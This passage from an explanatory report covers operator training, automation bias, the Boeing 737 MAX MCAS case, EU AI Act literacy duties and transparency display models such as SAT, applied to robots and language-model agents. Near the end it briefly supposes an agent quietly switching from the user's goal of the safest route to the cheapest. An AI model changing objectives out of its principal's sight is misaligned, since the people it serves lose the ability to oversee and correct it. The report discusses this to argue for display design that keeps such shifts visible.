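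The trained group also accepted the tool's judgments without question more often overall, which was usually correct. This acceptance correlated with trust in the tool among untrained controllers but not among trained ones. Perhaps the trained controllers were going by the situation instead of a general feeling about the tool, though the experiment doesn't establish that. It does show that training can correct people's trust ratings without improving their decisions, so a trainer who only surveys trust afterwards could easily think a course had worked when it hadn't.

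### Letting people see the system fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared telling people about failures with letting them experience some. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid sounded an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, but they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

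The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. The 100-minute test that followed had 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and shown missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
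| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most students who were only warned were unprepared for the first missed alarm. After it, they did nearly as well as the others, so they apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as they would have from the training. In a real control room, that failure could cause an accident. However, each group had only about a dozen people. The training also took place in the same session as the test, so the experiment can't show whether people would still have been checking a month later.

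Seeing the aid miss alarms in training did not protect people from its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same group in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training instead. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the plant any more often while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people treated the alarm and the diagnosis as functions that could fail separately.

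This is the functional specificity that Lee and See wanted, and it differs from Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between functions of the same component. It also adds to the training, because a trainer has to demonstrate a failure of every function that matters, which means at least five demonstrations for a routing aid with five such functions.

Checking more isn't always enough, either. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had called up 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had just looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have needed practice in interpreting the readings, which urging them to check would not provide.

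A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias and that simple practice can't overcome complacency. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Lee and See describe research consistent with this, in which people who monitored automation while doing other tasks missed many of its failures. Highly experienced pilots did too, and the result also held when faults were infrequent. When monitoring was people's only task, they caught almost every failure. If the problem is that operators are too busy, reducing their workload may help more than more training.

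The two conclusions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice with missed alarms cut the share of people who overlooked the first one from 80% to 18%, a large improvement that did not eliminate the error.

Practising on failures can also conflict with teaching expected reliability. Suppose an aid misses one fault in 500, and an operator deals with two faults a week. She will see a missed fault about once in five years, too rarely to learn from experience on the job. But if the aid misses two faults out of ten in training, she sees failures at 100 times the real rate and may conclude that the aid is hardly worth using. A trainer could reduce this risk by telling her the real rate and explaining that the exercise deliberately includes extra failures.

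### What drivers remember about cruise control

Research on adaptive cruise control has followed people for longer. The main experiment is in Beggiato and Krems (2013), *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, and Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives more detail. In a simulator, 51 drivers used the same system on the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks. Beforehand, 17 read a correct description of the system, 17 read an idealised one that omitted its problems, and 17 read one that added problems that never occurred.

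Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same problems as everyone else. It also grew among those who had read about extra problems, but from a lower starting point. Among those who had read the idealised description, it fell throughout. A company that hides a system's limits may therefore gain a little trust at first and lose more later.

The experiment also measured how much drivers worked on a visual task while driving, since a driver who expected trouble would sensibly do less of it. Correctly informed drivers cut back in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after the system had failed once. Unlike in the spacecraft experiment, reading about the limits was enough to change behaviour before the first failure. This may be because drivers could see the difficult situation on the road ahead, whereas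 operators have no sign that an alarm has been missed.

But the drivers gradually forgot problems they had read about but never encountered, and were already less alert to them by the second drive. On real roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust and skill levelled off after about five drives, or three and a half hours, and they too gradually forgot the limits they hadn't encountered. The dissertation recommends periodically reminding drivers of these limits, for example on the car's display.

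A driver can safely forget a problem that never occurs, but she can't distinguish it from one that occurs once in ten years and may kill her. Refresher training should probably concentrate on rare, serious failures, since people will remember the common ones from ordinary use.

### Introducing people to AI systems

Medical experts seem to want much the same information that Lee and See recommended. In *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know why the system had reached a particular answer, but they also asked about its known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had optimised it for, and its point of view, such as whether it tended to grade borderline cases severely. They compared this to knowing a colleague's habits before asking for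 a second opinion. The study did not test whether having this information improved their diagnoses.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested something closer to a full training programme in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their method looks for groups of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in words. In an onboarding session before they start work, users practise on examples from each group, get feedback and learn the rule. The training combines explanation with experience and focuses practice on the mistakes people actually make.

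In one task, onboarding improved people's accuracy by about 5% when they decided whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. People who received no onboarding, only a recommendation in each case about whether to rely on the AI, did worse and took longer. In a second task, answering questions with ChatGPT's help, onboarding made little difference. The researchers thought ChatGPT's explanations might already have indicated when to trust it. That would be surprising, because such explanations conveyed accuracy poorly in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

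General courses on AI may give less protection. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases, and those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. The training clearly didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

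What people learn about an AI system can also go out of date when the developer updates it. Suppose half the dispatcher's trips are on paved roads and half on unpaved ones, and she is right 80% of the time on both without help. Her training taught her to follow the aid on paved roads and override it on unpaved ones. Then an update improves the aid overall but moves its weak spot from unpaved roads to paved ones.

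| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right on paved roads | 95% | 70% |
| Aid right on unpaved roads | 60% | 95% |
| Aid right overall | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Dispatcher right, using the rule she learned | 87.5% | 75% |

She does 12.5 points worse even though the aid is five points better, but she could get back to 87.5% with a new rule. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that this can happen with real users when an update makes an AI more accurate but introduces errors they haven't learned to expect. So developers need to tell customers where a new version does worse, even if it does better on average, and employers need to repeat at least part of the training.

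### A system missing from the manual

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX got no training on one of its flight-control functions. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157, as Daniels (2020) recounts in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*.

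In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) trace the problem to the engines. Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines, which didn't fit under the wings of the older 737, so it mounted them further forward and higher up. This made it easier for pilots to point the nose too steeply upwards and risk a stall. Boeing also wanted the new model to fly like the old one, partly because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high in manual flight.

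In both accidents, a faulty sensor reported a steep angle that wasn't there, and MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots fought it without being able to tell what it was doing. All three kinds of information were missing:

| | What pilots needed to know | What Boeing gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether MCAS was active or had failed | No sign that it was active; Boeing had considered a separate failure light but dropped the idea |
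| Process | That it moved the stabiliser in response to a sensor reading | Nothing in the flight crew manual or the transition training |
| Purpose | That it was there to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s | Nothing in the flight crew manual or the transition training |

The omission was deliberate. In emails, Boeing called for removing MCAS from the manual and the training material, and the FAA agreed. Minutes of a Boeing meeting recorded a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The company thus treated training as a cost to avoid, assuming that pilots would never need to deal with MCAS. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later article, calls the case a catastrophic failure of transparency.

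Skraaning and colleagues think that seeing what MCAS was doing could have helped the pilots greatly. Training might have helped too, because a pilot who knew that MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensor could have connected a strange reading with a nose that kept dropping. But training may not have saved either aircraft, because the faulty sensor also set off other warnings that would have confused even a well-informed crew.

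The Indonesian investigators identified the missing information as a problem. Their statement, quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, also criticised the design and certification of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. Their final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), listed nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, one investigator said the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. One factor was the crew's poor manual flying, checklist use and communication, weaknesses that instructors had noticed in earlier training.

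The second crash is a further reason for doubt. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash, but that was months before the Ethiopian flight. The spacecraft experiment showed that telling people about a failure is not the same as letting them practise dealing with it, and pilots had little time to recognise the MCAS failure.

Operators may not need to learn about every automatic function. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and that too much information can overload people. They suggest that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had needed consistent readings from several sensors. A reasonable test is whether the operator may ever have to step in. Boeing judged that pilots would not have to step in with MCAS, which was wrong because one broken sensor could make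 the system dangerous.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies to take some action on staff training, although the EU weakened the general duty in July 2026. Article 4 originally required organisations that develop or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (earlier text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, taking account of what their staff already know and how they will use the system. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

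The regulation cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The European Commission had wanted to remove the duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

*AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the duty covers general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised systems. Companies don't need certificates or standardised courses. But if staff who don't understand an AI system cause harm, their employer may have breached its duty of care, so the regulator advises companies to keep training records. It also recommends refresher courses when a system or its use changes, which would help with the problem of updates.

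The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 regulation postponed both articles without changing their wording. As Cuatrecasas explains, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it confirmed that technical standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates.

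Awareness of over-reliance is a modest requirement. The students in the spacecraft experiment knew that their aid could fail and had been told to check it, yet 80% of those who had only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. A company could probably comply with Article 4 by giving its staff a general course on AI, without showing them how the system they use goes wrong.

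## How did the SAT model turn the guidelines into display requirements?

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model sorts what a display can show into three levels: what a system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen. This gave designers a more specific list than Lee and See had and added predictions about the current case, but it left out most of what they meant by purpose.

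### From bases of trust to levels of information

The model grew partly out of "Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trustability", a talk that Lee gave at a workshop in Florida in early 2012. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) reports that Lee proposed showing operators a system's purpose, process and performance, and the history of all three. He also suggested simplifying this information so that it doesn't overwhelm operators, for example by combining it in one graphic. Seppelt and Lee's cruise control display had already combined several measurements in a single shape.

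Chen and colleagues' report for the US Army Research Laboratory concerned agents, meaning robots or programs that sense their surroundings and pursue goals without constant direction. Operators sometimes doubted an agent's actions because they couldn't tell what state it was in or why it had acted. To decide what a display should show operators, the researchers combined Lee's proposal with two theories from 1995.

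One was Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing situation. They perceive its elements, comprehend what these mean together, and project what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, infers their goal from their positions, and judges whether they will attack.

The other was Rao and Georgeff's beliefs-desires-intentions account of agents. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. Suppose a supply robot believes a road is blocked, has goals of arriving on time and saving its battery, and commits to arriving on time by taking a steep detour. If the display shows only the detour, a soldier has to guess the belief and goals behind it.

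Endsley's theory is about what a person knows, but Chen and colleagues defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. A display can therefore be transparent even when the operator is busy with something else and knows nothing about the agent.

The table applies their three levels to the dispatcher's routing aid.

| Level | What the display shows | What the routing aid might show |
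|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Light truck to the clinic by the valley road" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The ridge road is shorter but too steep for this load" |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty | "85% chance of arriving before dark; the rain forecast is six hours old" |

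In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but the levels of the SAT model are independent. Chen and colleagues thought an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, which are in levels 1 and 3. If the clinic needs blood within the hour, the dispatcher could reasonably approve a route after seeing only the road and the arrival time. She would have less to read, but she would lose her best chance of noticing that the aid had mistakenly ruled out a better road.

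Researchers have mostly not tested displays that show levels 1 and 3 without level 2. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews several experiments based on the three levels, and the displays in these experiments all added the levels in order.

### Where purpose, process and performance went

Both schemes have three parts, but the parts don't correspond.

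| Basis of trust | Where the SAT model puts it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Level 1, as the agent's current goal |
| Process | Level 1 (planning and progress) and level 2 (reasoning and constraints) |
| Performance | Level 1 (current performance), level 2 (past performance) and level 3 (past performance, reliability and likelihood of error) |

Chen and colleagues don't explain why past performance appears twice, but soldiers can use it in two ways. Suppose the supply robot got stuck on a muddy slope last week. If the robot now avoids a similar slope, the incident helps explain its choice, which is level 2 information. If it plans to climb the slope, the incident helps a soldier judge whether it will succeed, which is level 3.

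Purpose changed the most. Chen and colleagues began with Lee and See's definition, but their example was an unmanned vehicle's "current purpose", such as detecting threats along a route. In level 1, purpose became only the current goal. A soldier can then see that the robot is heading for a rally point without learning that its designers never meant it for deep mud. Some of this information about design intent could return as a limitation in level 3, but an agent can only report a limit if its designers gave it a way to recognise it, and they may not have foreseen the situation.

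The SAT model is more detailed than Lee and See's guidelines. They had asked for intermediate results that operators can understand, and Level 2 lists some of what those results might cover, including limited resources, risks, feasibility and trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 adds a forecast for the current plan, much as a confidence display does. An operator given a record of past performance instead has to work out how it applies to that plan.

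Lee's proposal to show the agent's history is worth keeping even where the agent predicts its own success, because the soldier needs that history to check the forecasts. Suppose the robot gave each of its last ten plans a 90% chance of success, and only six succeeded. If its forecasts were accurate, a result that poor would occur only about 1% of the time, so the soldier should doubt the next "90%" too. A display with only the forecast would hide this.

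Because the SAT model is about displays, it also has no equivalent of Lee and See's advice to simplify the algorithm itself.

### One display, level by level

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and finds its own way to a rally point, which can mean taking a detour around an obstacle. Its human teammate also has to watch for threats, so researchers designed a panel of icons that she could read at a glance. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues and Bhaskara describe the version used in an experiment.

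| Level | What appears on the screen | What the soldier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A map with the robot's location and goal, resource indicators, and icons for its surroundings and what it thinks the squad is doing | Where it is going, what it has left, and whether it has misread the squad |
| 2 | An icon for the main motive behind its action, such as saving time | Why it chose the detour |
| 3, predictions | An icon for the predicted outcome, with one, two or three red blocks | Whether the detour will use few, a moderate amount or a severe amount of its resources |
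| 3, uncertainty | A solid red block beside a half-transparent one, and a larger, fainter area around a hazard icon | That resource use will be low but might be moderate, and that the hazard's exact position is unknown |

The levels are most useful in combination. The soldier couldn't tell from the route alone that the robot has made a poor choice. If she also sees that it is trying to save time, and that the detour will use a lot of its battery, she may realise that the time saved isn't worth the battery because the squad is going to wait at the rally point anyway.

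The levels did not always cover the same information. The 2014 plan for this robot put hazards in level 2, as constraints on its choices. For example, a hazard icon could warn that rough ground might make the robot overheat. In the later experiment, hazard icons belonged to level 1, as part of what the robot perceived. The shaded areas around those icons were part of the uncertainty information, which nominally belonged to level 3. Two displays labeled level 2 may therefore have little in common, so readers of the experiments need to check what was on the screen.

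A second project used the model for an agent that planned missions for several unmanned vehicles. One version of its display, which Bhaskara also describes, relied more on sentences. It showed for level 2 that one aircraft, Hawk, was the fastest available, and for level 3 that Hawk was predicted to arrive first. It also showed that the length of the search was uncertain, and gave the agent's assumption that the missing man "will be found quickly". The assumption takes longer to read than a red block, but an operator who knows that the man is hiding can see at once that it is wrong.

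The model specifies what information to show but not how to draw it. Chen and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell to draw vehicles larger if they can reach the target sooner and fainter if they are less suitable for the task. An operator could then see why the agent had passed over the nearest vehicle. But another version of the planner's display used a see-through vehicle icon to show uncertainty, so an operator who switched between the two could think a faint icon meant uncertainty when it meant the vehicle was unsuitable.

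Numerical probabilities can be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change looks fivefold when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead, and training people to interpret extreme values.

They also advised designers of military displays to state the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. This advice is harder to reconcile with appropriate trust. "90% likely to succeed" gives operators no more information than "10% likely to fail", so if it makes them accept more plans, the wording alone is responsible.

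### Transparency should sometimes lower trust

Chen and colleagues said they did not expect trust to increase with transparency. An operator who understands from the display that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Like Lee and See, they wanted trust to be calibrated.

They therefore proposed judging displays by people's decisions, counting correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Their scheme also includes a category that simpler ones omit, for cases where an operator rightly overrides bad advice but then chooses another bad option. Suppose the routing aid wrongly recommends the valley road 20 times. If the dispatcher overrides it 15 times but picks another impassable road five of those times, she has made only 10 good decisions. A display that made her suspicious without helping her find a better route could produce these results.

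According to the 2018 article, however, showing uncertainty can increase trust in a less reliable agent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that people come to trust the agent to signal its own limits. Such trust can be appropriate if it is specific enough. For example, a dispatcher might trust the aid's warnings completely while doubting the routes it warns her about. A single question about how much she trusts the aid would not capture this distinction, so a higher trust score after a display becomes more transparent isn't enough to show that the display worked.

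### The 2018 revision

By 2018 the researchers thought the original model was too limited for agents that could learn and work as teammates. It covered what the agent should tell the person but, according to *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), neglected what the AI needed to know. The revised version, the Dynamic SAT model, made transparency two-way, so people also share their goals, reasoning and expectations with the agent, and both sides keep track of who is responsible for what.

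Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues recommended that each part of the display let people correct the agent or give it information it lacks. For example, level 2 may list three constraints that the agent's plan satisfies. If the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, she can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. She can do this only because the display lists the constraints.

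The 2014 report had already listed letting operators modify a system's assumptions as a feature of transparent automation, but none of its three levels included it.

The revision also described how the levels affect each other over time. In one illustration, an autonomous vehicle predicts that it will reach a sign but gets stuck in mud. Because the prediction failed, the vehicle adopts a new goal, getting out of the mud, which changes its reasoning and its next prediction. A display has to update the goal, reasoning and prediction together. Showing the new goal with the old arrival time would be worse than never having shown an arrival time.

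The researchers had not yet tested two-way transparency when they proposed it. They thought a chat box would require either extensive user training or an agent that was very good at understanding ordinary language. Current language models have largely removed that obstacle, but people who can correct a plan can also make it worse, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

### Lyons's broader list

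Joseph Lyons had already proposed a broader scheme in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013). It consists of six "models", each a body of information that a robot and its users should share. The table's right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent of each in the SAT model.

| Lyons's model | What users should know | Nearest SAT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why people built the robot and the principles by which it deals with humans | None |
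| Task | Its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors | Levels 1 and 3 |
| Analytical | How it reaches decisions | Level 2 |
| Environment | What it knows about terrain, weather, threats and time limits | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Teamwork | Which tasks belong to the robot and which to the person | None until the 2018 revision |
| Human state | Whether it has detected that the person is overloaded, upset or tired | None; the 2018 revision covers mainly the person's goals and reasoning |

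Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering makes sense if the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but something has probably gone wrong if it shows that the robot is returning to base. Knowing the robot's current goal therefore helps people interpret its behavior.

Lyons suggested that training could convey the designers' intent and how the robot generally makes decisions. This is sensible, because facts that rarely change don't need to take up space on a screen that a soldier has two seconds to read. However, the research on cruise control suggests that the soldier may need reminding of them. Lyons also advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how people rely on it. That caution applies to the vehicle planner experiments,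 whose participants were college students.

The SAT model handles predictions better than Lyons's scheme, which has no separate category for them. The two are related, since Chen and colleagues cite later work by Lyons and Havig on building transparency into interfaces. More than a decade later, *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) names Lyons's scheme and the SAT model as the two widely recognised models of human-agent transparency.

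### Adapting the levels to language-model agents

Recent work has begun to apply similar levels to language-model agents, but divides the information differently. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes three transparency levels for AI agents in general, based on Endsley's theory. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) draws on both Endsley and the SAT model to design a system of language-model agents for air traffic control.

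| Information | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hildebrandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Current goal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Not assigned to a level |
| Reasoning | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Planned actions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Predicted outcomes | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The difference matters when designers shorten a display. Under the 2014 model, level 1 alone would show the dispatcher that the aid plans to send the truck by the valley road. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, level 1 would show her only the aid's current condition, such as whether it is receiving traffic data. Designers would do better to name the items they want than to ask for a level.

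Li and colleagues also suggest showing reasoning and predictions while people are planning or uncertain, and brief cues about the agent's state while it carries out the plan. A person who knows the task well can often infer the rest. Brief cues would reduce workload, but inferring the rest assumes that the agent is doing the task in the usual way, and the person needs to check that assumption when something goes wrong.

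In Hildebrandt's main example, an aircraft leaves its course to avoid bad weather. One agent detects the change. Others look up the required separation of five nautical miles, predict a conflict in four to five minutes, and find that controllers resolved similar cases by having an aircraft descend. The controller then sees the predicted conflict, the options and the precedents, marked as urgent. The agents can recommend a response but cannot issue commands to the aircraft.

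The 2014 model's squad robot used an explicit framework of goals, actions and events, so its designers could take reasons for the display from the planning process. Designers can't rely on a language model's own account of its reasoning in the same way. Hildebrandt's design partly addresses this problem with a log of which agents ran, in what order and with what inputs, and a database of rules and past cases. A controller can check that the five-mile rule exists and that the system looked it up. But many of the steps are themselves calls to a language model, and the log doesn't show what happened inside them.

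Several agents can also disagree. One might predict a conflict in four minutes while another predicts that the aircraft will stay apart. In Hildebrandt's design, a supervising agent resolves such contradictions before the controller sees the result, and the display shows how confident the system is. This keeps the screen simple, but the disagreement could be useful level 3 information because it would show the controller which prediction to check. Hildebrandt also warns that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. Hildebrandt proposes the design but does not test how controllers would use it.

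People who build such systems also seem to need transparency for debugging. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), early developers of multi-agent systems discussed showing the exchanges between agents as a group chat or a process diagram. One said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens, and then need to trace the interactions to find out why. A complete transcript suits debugging, but an operator deciding whether to approve the next action needs something much shorter.

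An agent's current goal may also be less stable than that of a robot heading to a rally point. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) argue that agentic AI can act in open-ended ways and change its objectives along the way, so people and agents have to keep their understanding aligned as plans unfold. A display that shows only the latest goal could hide an important change. If the dispatcher asked for the safest route and the agent has since started looking for the cheapest, she needs to see both goals and what caused the switch. Lee's suggestion that a display should include the history of a system's purpose would be useful here.

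## Do people make better decisions with more transparent displays?

People often make better decisions when a display shows more of a system's reasoning and predictions, but in several experiments they improved only by accepting more of the system's good advice. The evidence on whether they also catch more of its mistakes is mixed. They seem most likely to catch a mistake when the display gives them one clear fact to compare with something they already know.

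Many of the experiments used displays that follow the SAT model, adding an agent's reasoning, predictions and sometimes uncertainty to a basic display of what it is doing. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists Lee and See's guidelines among the model's foundations. These experiments also test those guidelines fairly directly. Unlike most of the experiments available to Lee and See, they kept the automation the same and changed what people saw.

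### Choosing a plan for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays for college students directing a group of unmanned vehicles. A planning agent proposed which vehicles to send and by what route, and the students decided whether to go ahead. The first display showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its predictions and uncertainty.

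In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, students did best with the fullest display. They followed the agent more often when it was right and overrode it more often when it was wrong. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer to respond or reporting a higher workload.

Because the fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, the experiment couldn't show which had helped. Stowers and colleagues (2020) repeated it with the two separated. Their simplest display already included the agent's reasoning, the next added predictions, and the fullest added uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Students again did best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they took significantly longer to respond.

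The extra time may have come from reading the additional information. It may also have come from the layout, because Stowers and colleagues had moved the information from the map to a separate area below it. Seppelt and Lee's cruise control display, which combined several measurements in a single shape, suggests that designers can add information without giving people more to read.

People may not like the displays that help them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of a similar vehicle interface. When the display showed uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall. A company that chose between two versions by user preference could easily pick the worse one.

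### Keeping track of a robot

Experiments on the squad robot tested only whether people understood what the robot was doing. In the study by Boyce and colleagues, 45 students watched a simulated robot travel along a route and answered questions about it, but they had no decisions to make. Fifteen saw only the current state of the robot's resources, such as its battery. Another 15 also saw zones that would help or hinder it, such as rough ground. The remaining 15 saw all of this, plus the robot's projected resources at the end of the route and shading that marked uncertain zones.

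The additional information made little difference to how well students kept track of the robot. On four questions that every group could answer from its display, the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%, and no two groups differed significantly. Students who could see the zones scored higher when asked why the robot's resources had just fallen (about 82%, compared with 31% for students who couldn't), but that only shows that people can report information when it is on the screen.

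Students with the fullest display seem to have ignored much of it. When asked which parts they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 named the current status icon and none named the predicted resources. Boyce and colleagues thought the study was too small for firm conclusions and best treated as a pilot.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also reviews a later experiment with a more sensitive design, which compared each participant's results across four versions of the display. Participants also had to watch for threats. When the display added the robot's predictions to its reasoning, people understood the robot's reasons better and were better at predicting what it would do. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between the displays.

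Neither experiment tested whether people who understand a robot better step in at better moments, though they should be able to. The vehicle-planning experiments are stronger evidence about decisions because the students had to accept or reject a plan.

### A reason that helped, and a detail that didn't

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would catch more bad advice if they knew the reason for it. Sixty people guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, six of which were wrong. A map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and messages from a commander confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared.

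Each participant used one of three displays. The simplest showed only RoboLeader's suggestion. The second added the reason for the suggestion, such as dense fog ahead. The third added both the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Share of wrong suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 46% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
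| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 56% |

Showing the reason had a large effect, probably because people then knew what to check. Someone who learns that RoboLeader suggested a detour to avoid fog, and remembers a message that the fog has lifted, can see at once that the detour is unnecessary. If she sees only the suggestion, she has to work out which of the commander's messages matters. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

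Adding the age of the information undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues thought the age was ambiguous. A participant who reads that a fog report is an hour old doesn't know how long fog usually lasts, so the age gives her more to think about without helping her decide what to do.

This result is awkward for designers because the age of a forecast is sensible to include in a transparent display. The dispatcher might well want to know that her routing aid's rain forecast is six hours old. That information could be more useful to her if the display also showed what the age implied, for example that a storm warning had come out since the forecast. Wright and colleagues did not test such a display.

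People who saw RoboLeader's reason for a suggestion, but not how old that reason was, made the best decisions and reported the least trust in it. Since a third of its suggestions were wrong, this is roughly what Lee and See meant by designing for appropriate trust.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues showed people the hazards on the suggested route as well as on the planned one. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, perhaps because people who could already compare the two routes learned little from them. The value of showing a reason can therefore depend on what else the display shows. Individual differences mattered more in this experiment, and seeing the agent's reasoning seemed to make decisions worse among people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency with automation.

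### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. On each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles, and an aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weights given to these measures varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. After each mission, students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

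In every mission, the display showed how much weight the aid gave each measure. In half the missions, it also showed the aid's calculations. Bar charts showed the final figures for both vehicles, with a symbol for each condition included in the calculation and the amount added or subtracted for it.

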